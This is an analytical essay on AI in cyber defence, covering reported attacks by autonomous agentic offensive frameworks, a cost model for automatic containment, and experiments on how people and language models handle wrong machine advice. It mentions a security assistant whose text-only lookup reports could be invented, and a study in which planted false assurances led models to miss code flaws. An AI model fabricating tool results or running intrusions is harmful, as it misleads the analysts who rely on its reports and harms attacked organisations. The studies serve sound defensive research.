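On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion and that developers originally built for authorised security testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC considers these tools faster, cheaper and more thorough than unaided attackers. It also found that they exploit no new weaknesses, that their activity is conspicuous enough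 to detect easily, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

CISA followed on 30 November. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. Some intrusions now go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes, which Zorz argues is too fast for people alone to respond to.

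British officials had made a similar argument in July, when the NCSC announced a national defence system that would use AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the agency as saying that activities that once took weeks could now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to respond. Yet Martin also reports a recent warning from David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The two positions are compatible, because attacks can become too fast for people to handle before automated defences are reliable enough to replace them.

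### Hutchins's objection

*Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) disputes that AI has changed much and that defenders need AI in reply. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm as it spread around the world in 2017, draws much of his case from history. In 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection becomes more than 130 in a minute. Without using AI, the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

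The Slammer worm shows that fast attacks are not new. It is less useful for understanding current attacks, because a worm attacks one flaw in the same way each time, and closing that flaw stops it everywhere. An AI agent can look for another route when it finds one closed.

Hutchins also points out that breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In reply, the blog post on Anthropic's report says that attackers could get generative AI about a year before that. This correction does little to support the claim that AI caused the decline, because CrowdStrike offers little evidence of a causal link for any year.

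The post's better complaint is that Hutchins treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid but dismisses the 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled groups reported in the same announcement. This is partly justified, because a breakout time comes from two timestamps, while an analyst has to decide which groups to label "AI-enabled". But outsiders can't inspect the timestamps, the labelling, or Hutchins's own experience of criminal infrastructure, on which he bases his view that few attackers use generative AI.

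That view looks weaker now than when he published it on 3 September 2026, at the start of the rise that the NCSC later reported. In November the security company Check Point described what it had seen inside the consoles of attackers who use Artex, the most prominent of the new frameworks. These attackers set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, according to Gibson (2026) in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*.

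Hutchins's argument about response has held up much better, because it doesn't depend on who or what is attacking. An alert has to pass through triage, an incident report and a review before anyone removes the attacker, and in many organisations the security operations centre doesn't control that last step. This can take days. Hutchins observes that if removal takes 30 minutes and breakout takes 29, the attacker can break out before being removed, even if a system judges alerts in milliseconds. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, whom Zorz quotes, similarly says that an alert may take seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

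Hutchins would rather make the attacker's next step impossible than depend on responding in time. His main example is the theft of passwords and other credentials from a computer's memory. Windows can keep these in a protected area that an intruder can't read, and it can give every machine a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't unlock the rest. Firewalls can stop ordinary office computers from connecting to each other, which they rarely need to do.

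Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed, so prompt patching cannot keep everyone out. Hutchins accepts that some attackers will get in, and he favours responding to them automatically. Attempts to steal credentials from memory rarely have an innocent explanation, so he would have the software isolate the machine and lock the account immediately, a policy he calls "shoot first, ask questions later". Standard endpoint software can already do this with a fixed rule. He objects to using language models to make the decision, and to treating a fast response as a substitute for a well-protected network.

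### When to act without waiting

Hutchins defends his policy by comparing costs. An operator can reconnect a computer, but can't undo a ransomware attack. A short calculation makes the comparison precise. Suppose an alert arrives, and the choice is between containing the machine at once and waiting for an operator to check. Let

- p be the chance that the alert is real,
- C be the cost of containing the machine if the alert is false,
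- D be the extra loss to expect from waiting if the alert is real.

Acting at once does harm only when the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting does harm only when the alert is real, so its expected cost is p × D. Acting at once is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D)

If a wrong action and a delay would do equal harm, acting on an alert is justified only when the alert is more likely real than false. A 10% chance that it is real is enough if a delay would do nine times as much harm as a wrong action.

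To estimate D, one needs the chance that the attacker breaks out during the wait. A simple assumption is that breakout times follow an *exponential distribution*, in which the attacker is equally likely to break out in any given minute, however long the intrusion has already lasted. With a mean of 29 minutes, the chance that a wait of w minutes is too late is

1 − e^(−w/29)

For a ten-minute wait this is about 29%. If $1 million is at stake, and containment saves all of it before breakout and none afterwards, D is that share of $1 million, or about $292,000. If a wrong action costs $20,000, for example by disrupting a small team for a day, the threshold is 20,000 / (20,000 + 292,000), or about 6%. If it costs $2 million, because the machine runs a factory or a payment system, the threshold is about 87%. The table gives the results for other waits.

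| Wait for an operator | Chance that it is too late | Act at once above this p, if a wrong action costs $20,000 | Act at once above this p, if a wrong action costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 37% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 29% | 6% | 87% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 2% | 70% |

In the earlier example, only one in a hundred of the detector's alerts was real, which is below every threshold in the table. Its alerts need to be checked before any action is taken, even if the check takes an hour and a wrong action does little harm. At the stricter setting in the same example, 44% of alerts were real (eight of every 18). That is enough to justify immediately isolating an office computer, but not a payment system. A system with the 99% precision that Microsoft reports for automatic attack disruption would exceed every threshold.

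Faster checking also weakens the case for automatic response, although people who argue that operators are too slow often treat the two as one package. If machine learning collects the evidence so quickly that an operator can decide in one minute instead of ten, the threshold for an action that causes little disruption rises from 6% to 37%, and many alerts that justified immediate containment no longer do.

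This assumes the operator is right. Suppose instead that operators wrongly close one real alert in ten, and that each mistake leads to the full loss. The threshold then falls from 37% to 13% after a one-minute wait, but only from 6.4% to 5.2% after a ten-minute wait, because most of the danger in the longer wait comes from the delay. Operator error therefore affects this decision most when operators are fast.

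The exponential assumption is convenient but probably wrong in detail. It implies that about 1.5% of attackers break out within 27 seconds, so a sample of about 64 intrusions would be expected to contain one that fast. If CrowdStrike timed many more than that, very quick breakouts are rarer than the formula implies. However, a few very slow intrusions can raise an average, in which case the typical attacker is quicker than the mean suggests. The formula also treats an attacker who has been inside for 25 minutes the same as one who has just arrived, although the first is presumably closer to breaking out.

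Breakout is also only a rough marker of loss. An attacker who has reached a second machine has not yet encrypted the whole network, so D may be lower than the table assumes. An attacker who steals data from the first machine within four minutes does the damage without breaking out.

Prevention affects the calculation by changing D. If firewalls between machines doubled the mean breakout time to 58 minutes, acting after a ten-minute wait would be too late 16% of the time instead of 29%, and the threshold for the cheap action would rise to about 11%. The defenders could then check more alerts before acting.

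### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows exactly the probability p that an alert is real, but for a single decision the operator can use an average. If an alert is equally likely to belong to a type that is real 2% of the time or one that is real 30% of the time, the operator can use 16%. This can mislead the operator if the estimate itself is biased, for instance because a model's score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such alerts are real, or because a vendor measured precision on other customers' networks.

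How much an error in estimating p matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 6%, the decision is the same whether p is 30% or 60%, but if the threshold is 87%, mistaking 80% for 95% reverses the decision. Organisations therefore need the best evidence about p where wrong actions do the most harm. They are likely to have the least evidence there, because few would let software experiment on a payment system. To be 95% confident that a system's precision is at least 99%, a team would have to see about 300 correct containments in a row, and most organisations don't suffer that many serious attacks in a decade.

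**Errors can repeat across many machines.** The software applies the rule to each alert separately. Suppose a new program triggers the same alert on 200 computers, and each alert has a 10% chance of being real. Each exceeds the 6% threshold, so the software isolates all 200 computers. But the alerts share one cause, so either all are false or all belong to a single intrusion with $1 million at stake. Isolating all the computers by mistake costs 200 × $20,000, or $4 million, while D is still only $292,000. The correct threshold is therefore about 93%, far above the 10% chance that the alerts are real.

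Even this understates the damage, because isolating 200 computers can do more than 200 times as much harm as isolating one. Colleagues can cover for one missing machine, but not for a whole department. Security software is especially prone to errors that affect many machines at once, because they all run the same version. In July 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate before a person reviews its decisions would reduce the risk, but would also slow the response to an attack that really is spreading.

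The rule treats the probability p as fixed for a given alert, but attackers can change it by faking signs of an intrusion. Each false signal costs them very little but costs the defender $20,000. If the defender reacts by ignoring that type of alert, the attackers can use the technique they were faking in a real intrusion.

They can also make containment less useful. Hutchins describes teams that wipe the machine that raised an alert after the intruder has already used stolen credentials to move to another. Acting at once then saves much less than D and warns the attacker.

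Attackers who adapt by moving slowly may be the hardest to counter. The NCSC expects that future attack frameworks could put stealth first. An agent that moved slowly and behaved like an administrator would lower p, because the alerts it triggered would resemble harmless ones. It would also lower D, because a ten-minute wait would rarely be too late. The rule would therefore favour waiting on each alert.

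## Experiments on people working with machine advice

The value of waiting for an operator depends on how long the operator takes and how often the operator is wrong. Incident records seldom settle either point, because they don't show what the same person would have done with different software. An experiment can settle both by randomly choosing which participants get a tool and which work without it. Researchers can also plant wrong advice to see how people respond to it, since a good tool makes so few errors that a short test might otherwise contain none.

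### A trial of a phishing agent

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious messages. Analysts then check these messages, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft has built an AI agent to do this checking. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft worked with it.

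Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each one the analyst could open a folder of evidence, such as screenshots, the email's text and a list of its links, and then had to call it malicious or not malicious before moving on. Bono, who works for Microsoft, assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What the analysts saw |
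|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | The evidence only |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent had flagged came first | The evidence only |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent had flagged came first | The evidence, the agent's verdict and its reasons |

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes for it. To plant a miss, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached reasons that suited a harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for instance, came with the explanation for a genuine one. To plant a false alarm, Bono did the reverse with a harmless email. Every analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts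 and 95% of its harmless verdicts were right, which was true of their queues.

### Where the speed came from

Analysts with the agent made up to 6.5 times as many true detections per minute as the Control group. The measure is

true detections per minute = (m × r) / t

where m is the share of emails in the queue that are malicious, r is the share of those that the analyst recognises, and t is the average number of minutes spent on an email.

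The agent improves this figure mostly by raising m. Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. About 12% of the original collection was malicious. If the agent sorts the emails perfectly, only malicious ones remain in the queue, and this sorting alone raises m by a factor of 8.4. The gain per minute is smaller, mainly because the Aware group spent longer on each malicious email.

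No group worked with the shortened queue. The Aware group read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated what they would have achieved if they had seen only the flagged ones. A similar calculation for the Blind group, who knew nothing about the agent, shows that shortening the queue alone accounted for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17%.

The figure of 6.5 assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples put its precision and its recall (the share of malicious emails it catches) both at about 80%. With those error rates the gain falls to 5.0, and if 20% of the reported emails are malicious, it falls to 3.1. These gains are still large, but the measure does not count attacks that the agent misses, because an email that never reaches an analyst uses none of the analyst's time. An agent that missed half of all attacks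 would get the same score, as long as its alarms were equally accurate.

When both groups read the whole queue, the Aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the Control group 56.9. Chance could easily explain this gap, since one at least as large would appear in 47% of such trials if the agent made no difference (p = 0.471). The trial therefore offers little evidence that verdicts and explanations make analysts faster at the same work, and nearly all the time saved came from reading fewer emails.

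The Aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 for the Control group, and slightly less time than the Control group on harmless ones. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they match the totals only if they are minutes.) Bono takes the difference as a sign that the agent directed people's attention to the emails that deserved it. The order of the emails may also explain it, since most of the malicious ones were at the front of the Aware group's queue, when people were still getting used to the task.

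### What the analysts did with wrong verdicts

The table compares how often the two groups judged an email wrongly, depending on what the agent had made of it.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, wrongly (planted false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, wrongly (planted miss) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

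Analysts who could see that the agent had cleared a malicious email were nearly three times as likely to miss it as those who could not. Each analyst had only one such email, and about 26 of 56 missed it in the first group, compared with about nine of 52 in the second. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

The order of the emails may explain part of this effect. In the Aware group's queue, the planted miss always came after the flagged emails, in a set of 20 where it was the only attack. In the Control group's queue, it could come anywhere. People who have just read 15 harmless newsletters may expect the next email to be harmless too. The Blind group read the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does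 not report how often that group missed the planted attack.

It's also debatable whether the Aware group showed automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The group knew that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. The verdicts made them less suspicious of cleared emails in general. This caused some errors but prevented many others, since the Control group wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails among them malicious.

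The pay scheme encouraged such trust. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on both points and speed. An analyst who accepted all 20 "harmless" verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 19 points on them. The error rates in the table imply an average of about 18.5 for the Aware group and 15.7 for the Control group. The Control group's suspicion would have been worthwhile only if catching an attack were worth about 14 times as much as clearing a harmless email, instead of four. Missing a phishing email that leads to a stolen administrator's password seems easily that much worse than misjudging a harmless one, so the same trust could be a mistake at work even though it was sensible in the trial.

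Bono found no comparable effect for planted false alarms and concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, but the evidence for this is weak. The Aware group's error rate was 6 points higher, and with so few analysts the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 25 points higher. Both groups got about half of these emails wrong, so the emails were probably hard to judge with or without advice, and Bono created them all from five originals. In normal use, analysts would work for months on a queue of mostly malicious emails. Over that time they could easily develop a habit of approving every verdict, and a session of less than an hour would not reveal it.

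### Should anyone read the cleared emails?

Bono argues that nobody should review emails the agent has judged harmless. Analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway, so reviewing the emails takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion, because its product already closes such emails without an analyst reading them, and most of the measured gain comes from doing so.

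The trial doesn't show that the practice is safe. With an agent that misses one attack in five, analysts who read only the flagged emails would have a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the Control group. The Aware group happened to include fewer beginners, who tended to catch more attacks, and adjusting for this reduces the gap to 4 points (p = 0.497). Chance could explain that gap, but this doesn't justify Bono's inference that productivity improves without reducing protection. Working back from the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 15 points worse to 8 points better. The trial was too small to establish whether recall would stay within three points of the manual figure, which Bono had set out to learn.

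The error rates also count against the claim that reading cleared emails adds little protection. The Aware group missed 46% of the planted attacks but caught the rest despite the misleading verdicts. If they had read every email, their recall would have been about 0.81 instead of 0.70, slightly above the Control group's.

Whether that is worth the effort depends on the volume of email. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week, 12% of them malicious, and the agent has the 80% precision and recall that Microsoft measured. It will clear about 880 emails, including 24 attacks. The error rates and reading times from the trial then give:

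| What analysts do with the cleared emails | Analyst hours a week | Attacks caught, out of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read them with the agent's verdict | 26 | 13 | 120 |
| Read them without the verdict | 35 | 20 | 300 |

A company might reasonably decline to spend 26 hours a week on 13 phishing emails, but it should know how many attacks it is letting through. Reading a random tenth of the cleared emails with the verdicts hidden would take three or four hours a week. It would catch only about two attacks, but it would let the company estimate how many the agent was missing.

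The table probably overstates how well analysts would perform in practice. Bono made the planted misses from malicious emails that the agent had recognised, and the attacks that fool it in practice may be better disguised and fool people too. Real misses would also be rarer among the cleared emails than in the trial (about one in 37 instead of one in 20), which may make analysts less watchful. Both points support Bono's conclusion, although Bono's argument for it used neither.

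Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Removing people because of their results can distort a comparison, but three of the 13 were in the Aware group and four were in the Control group, which is too few to explain a 29-point gap in missed attacks.

### Other tests of security assistants

Microsoft ran an earlier trial of its general security assistant, Copilot, between October 2023 and January 2024. Edelman, Bono and colleagues describe it in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024). In the trial, 147 security professionals, about half of whom had Copilot, investigated two staged attacks. Those with Copilot were 7% more accurate and, after an adjustment for accuracy, 23% faster. But they were 26% slower at choosing how to respond to the attack. This was the shortest task, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

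Products have changed so much since then that these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The parallel test with 149 novices produced a more useful result. Those with Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes, but those without it had taken only five minutes longer. Many people without Copilot gave up early, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the discrepancy is a good reason not to measure a tool's speed by asking its users.

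The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports larger gains from Dropzone AI, a commercial agent that investigates alerts. In the study, 148 people each investigated two alerts, one about a publicly accessible storage folder and one about failed logins. With the agent, they were 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. They reached the right conclusion 97% and 85% of the time with the agent, compared with 68% and 63% without it.

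The same study scored how many of seven expected steps each person covered. Between the first alert and the second, this score fell by 29% for people working alone and by 16% for people with the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the smaller drop to resistance to fatigue, but two alerts are a weak test of fatigue, and if everyone received them in the same order, the second may have been harder. The published summary also mentions no deliberately wrong advice, so the results show how people perform with a helpful agent but not whether they would notice bad advice.

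The way a tool explains its verdicts may affect how critically people read them. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 students sort 16 alerts each, with four styles of explanation. They were quickest with a short written rationale, at 16.7 seconds per alert, but judged only 71% of the alerts correctly, and novices sometimes accepted the text uncritically. Accuracy was 82% when the screen showed a confidence bar and let them open the rationale. Each person saw only four alerts per style and decided in seconds, whereas Li and colleagues observed decisions taking 10 to 20 minutes in practice. The results are a reason to test explanations before deploying them, but support little beyond that. Rajhans works for a security vendor and describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

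### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Training might protect people from bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for signs of this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public in nine countries. To match the cadets, they limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

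Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, either from an "AI algorithm" or from a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

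The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%. Across all recommendations, cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the recommendation came from a well-tested source and 4.6% when the source was still in testing, while the public made no such distinction. The cadets responded almost identically to advice from an AI and from a person, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice of any kind.

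Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count people as rejecting correct advice when they had already given the same answer and kept it. If 702 people each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on four in nine of them, there would be 1,560 trials. That is close to the 1,592 in the analysis, which therefore appears to include trials in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI.

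The cadets' advantage may not come from training. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance and gave them good reason to take advice. The difference persisted after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the study did not randomly assign people to military training, so it can't separate the effect of training from differences that existed before the cadets entered West Point.

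The cadet results are even harder to apply to cyber operators. The cadets were students on an introductory international relations course, making ten quick decisions with nothing at stake. A security analyst works through hundreds of alerts, usually has time to look things up, and may have used the same tool for a year. The experiment also measured only what people do with wrong advice, not what they do when a machine gives no warning. The federal agency whose web server had no endpoint protection was in that situation, and analysts whose software closes alerts automatically are in it every day.

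### What makes people correct a machine

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a much larger sample to study when people overrule a machine. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables.

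Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The typing requirement led the first group to reject fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A security product that requires a written reason before an analyst can overrule a verdict might have a similar effect. It would prevent some careless overrides but let some attacks through, and the harm from those attacks could outweigh the benefit even if the analyst's overall accuracy improved.

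A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This is weak evidence against the idea that analysts will learn caution by seeing a tool fail, though three examples may be too few to teach it.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that makes people careful may explain the difference. Even if scepticism was the cause, hiring sceptics would be a crude remedy, because they also rejected more correct suggestions.

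The type of error most affected whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. If analysts behave similarly, they will usually notice when a tool quotes the wrong internet address but often miss a plausible misreading of what an administrator's script does, which is the kind of error a company most needs a skilled person to catch.

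The experiment also bears on Bono's claim that the agent directed analysts' attention to malicious emails. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. If the phishing analysts also worked more slowly at the start, the extra time they spent on emails at the front of the queue would be partly due to the emails' position.

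### Working against a countdown

Arguments for machine advice in cyber defence usually assume that operators are under time pressure. None of the security experiments varied time pressure, but a medical one did. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The staff did this first without AI, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

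The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers then checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the level a tissue sample needs for a common genetic test. They counted automation bias when someone who had been right alone saw an AI estimate on the wrong side and switched to that side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In 29 others, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. Average speed or accuracy in security trials could hide the same problem if the errors fall near the threshold for a decision.

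Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 cases out of 280 in each condition. The countdown did seem to make the errors worse, with a mean error in those cases of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure rely more on the AI, and across all the images participants did give its estimate more weight during the countdown (0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from ignoring the AI to copying it, p = 0.017). The evidence for this increase in weight is stronger than the evidence for more severe errors, which comes from only 19 cases in each condition. Individual errors varied so much that the eight-point gap could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

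Some of the 38 cases may not be due to the AI. Visual estimates vary from one day to the next, and a person who says 27% in one round may say 23% in the other without any advice. A comparison group that repeated the task alone would have shown how often this happens.

An analyst who has ten seconds to approve isolating a server faces a similar countdown. If the pathology result carries over, time pressure would lead the analyst to give wrong advice more weight, though not necessarily to follow it more often. Somewhat reassuringly, participants with more years in the profession relied less on the AI.

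### When a language model does the checking

If people accept wrong clearances, a company might have a second piece of software check the clearances instead. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models are more critical of other tools than people are. They gave models from four Chinese companies short pieces of code with notes from an automatic code analyser, and asked them to look for security flaws. The code came in pairs, one version with a real flaw and the other with the flaw repaired.

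Some of the notes were false. On flawed code, a *false assurance* stated that the missing safety check was present and cited a specific line, visible to the model, that did not contain it. On repaired code, a *false alarm* stated that the new safety check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, so that only the notes' correctness varied.

False assurances lowered the models' detection rate for flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes improved it. One DeepSeek model, for example, correctly cleared 67% of repaired code when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. The alarm directed the model to the right line, where it found the safety check that the analyser had reported missing.

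The pattern resembles the one in the phishing trial, where analysts often accepted a wrong clearance but showed no detectable tendency to follow a wrong alarm. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm gives readers something to look for, while an assurance gives them a reason to stop looking, which could explain both results. The DeepSeek model's written answers support this, since it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the same model only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it was able to find most of the errors but had not been checking for them.

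Telling a model to be careful is not a reliable fix. Liu and Gao tested an instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy by 18 points on the examples they had used to choose the instruction, but by only 8 on new ones, which could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). For a model from Alibaba, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

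The effect varied in size between models, and the notes hardly affected one model because it called nearly everything flawed. The study included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and most of those it tested ran without extended reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. In practice they would also face harder errors, because Liu and Gao designed every false note so that it could be refuted by reading a single function. A second model that checks an email agent's clearances would often have to look for evidence the agent never collected. Giving it the agent's explanation as a starting point would save time but might also lead it to stop looking for that evidence.

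## Studies inside working security centres

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors, but the participants know they are being watched and take part for only a few hours. Researchers who study a working security centre see analysts handle their own alerts, sometimes for months. However, these studies usually have no control group, and the researchers seldom know for certain which alerts were real attacks.

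### Measured response times

The best-known measurement comes from Microsoft. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu found that organisations' adoption of the company's assistant, Security Copilot, was associated with a 30.13% fall in mean time to resolution.

They used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which takes the change at organisations that adopted the tool and subtracts the change over the same period at organisations that didn't. Suppose the average falls from 20 hours to 12 among adopters and from 20 to 18 among the rest. Two hours of the adopters' eight-hour drop would probably have happened without the tool, so the estimated effect of adoption is six hours. The comparison also removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, such as one having larger teams throughout.

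The method can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A company that buys an AI assistant may also hire analysts that quarter. Or it may buy the assistant after an unusually bad few months, when results were likely to improve anyway. Bono, Grana and Xu couldn't observe these factors, so they report an association and don't claim that Copilot caused the fall.

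Closing an incident sooner does not necessarily mean stopping the attack sooner. A team can isolate a machine within two minutes but keep the incident open for two days while it restores files and writes the report. An assistant that drafts the report shortens those two days, but it does not help the team isolate the machine faster.

The average also mixes real attacks with false alarms. Suppose a team handles 95 false alarms that take an hour each and five real attacks that take 20 hours each. The average is 117 minutes. If an assistant cuts the false alarms to 20 minutes each, the average falls by about a third, to 79 minutes, even though the real attacks take as long as before.

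Microsoft's own researchers estimated statistically that organisations using Security Copilot took 30% less time to close incidents. A Microsoft marketing sheet says that the organisations themselves report this reduction, "enabling faster threat containment", but the estimate measures time to closure, not containment.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used other measures, examined 378 adopters and found 22.88% fewer alerts per incident. In its marketing sheet, Microsoft attributes this to analysts stopping attacks earlier, before they set off more alerts. That is possible, but silencing a noisy detector would also reduce alerts per incident.

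The follow-up also found that adopters were 68.44% less likely to reopen an incident. This matters because a team can speed up by closing incidents carelessly, but some of those would have to be reopened. The result depends heavily on how the researchers filtered the data. Without the filtering, the fall was 18.90% and not statistically significant. A team also reopens an incident only if somebody notices the mistake, so an attack that everyone overlooked counts as correctly closed. Bono and colleagues again make no causal claim.

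### An assistant built on the job

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant called the Companion in a university's security centre. An analyst gives it a ticket number, and it runs the chain of lookups, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. For the last four months of the fieldwork, the researchers offered it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced enough to catch its errors. Six of them chose to use it on the 108 tickets that the researchers analysed.

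Analysts initially ran only three tickets through the Companion in more than four weeks. It reported its lookups as text, so they couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of every page it consulted, which the language model couldn't fake because it produced only text. Use rose from 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

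A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that the Companion made the right lookups. On 12 tickets its tools returned nothing, and the analyst had to supply the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the order of the lookups, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Banstola and colleagues scored how much of each draft remained in the report the analyst filed. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses as the draft. The median was 98% with analysts' own instructions and 70% with the original ones. Banstola and colleagues believe that analysts trust the Companion more once they have adapted it. A simpler explanation is that a draft in the analyst's preferred style needs less editing.

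They seldom argued with it. On 91 of the 108 tickets the analyst sent no further message after starting the investigation, and then either took the draft nearly whole or wrote a new report. The verdicts are more informative than the wording:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
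| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts lowered the Companion's verdict 34 times and raised it twice. Many of the reductions look sensible. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts came from a single rule about a tunnelling service that hides where traffic is going. The analysts knew that students on a university network routinely set up such tunnels, but the Companion lacked this information. In another case, the Companion linked a computer to malware that the alert had mentioned only as background.

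But analysts overturned none of the Companion's 38 "harmless" verdicts. The verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody investigated the tickets independently, so the Companion and the analyst may both have cleared the same attack. In the phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. At that rate, if two of the 38 verdicts were wrong, analysts would have missed both about one time in five.

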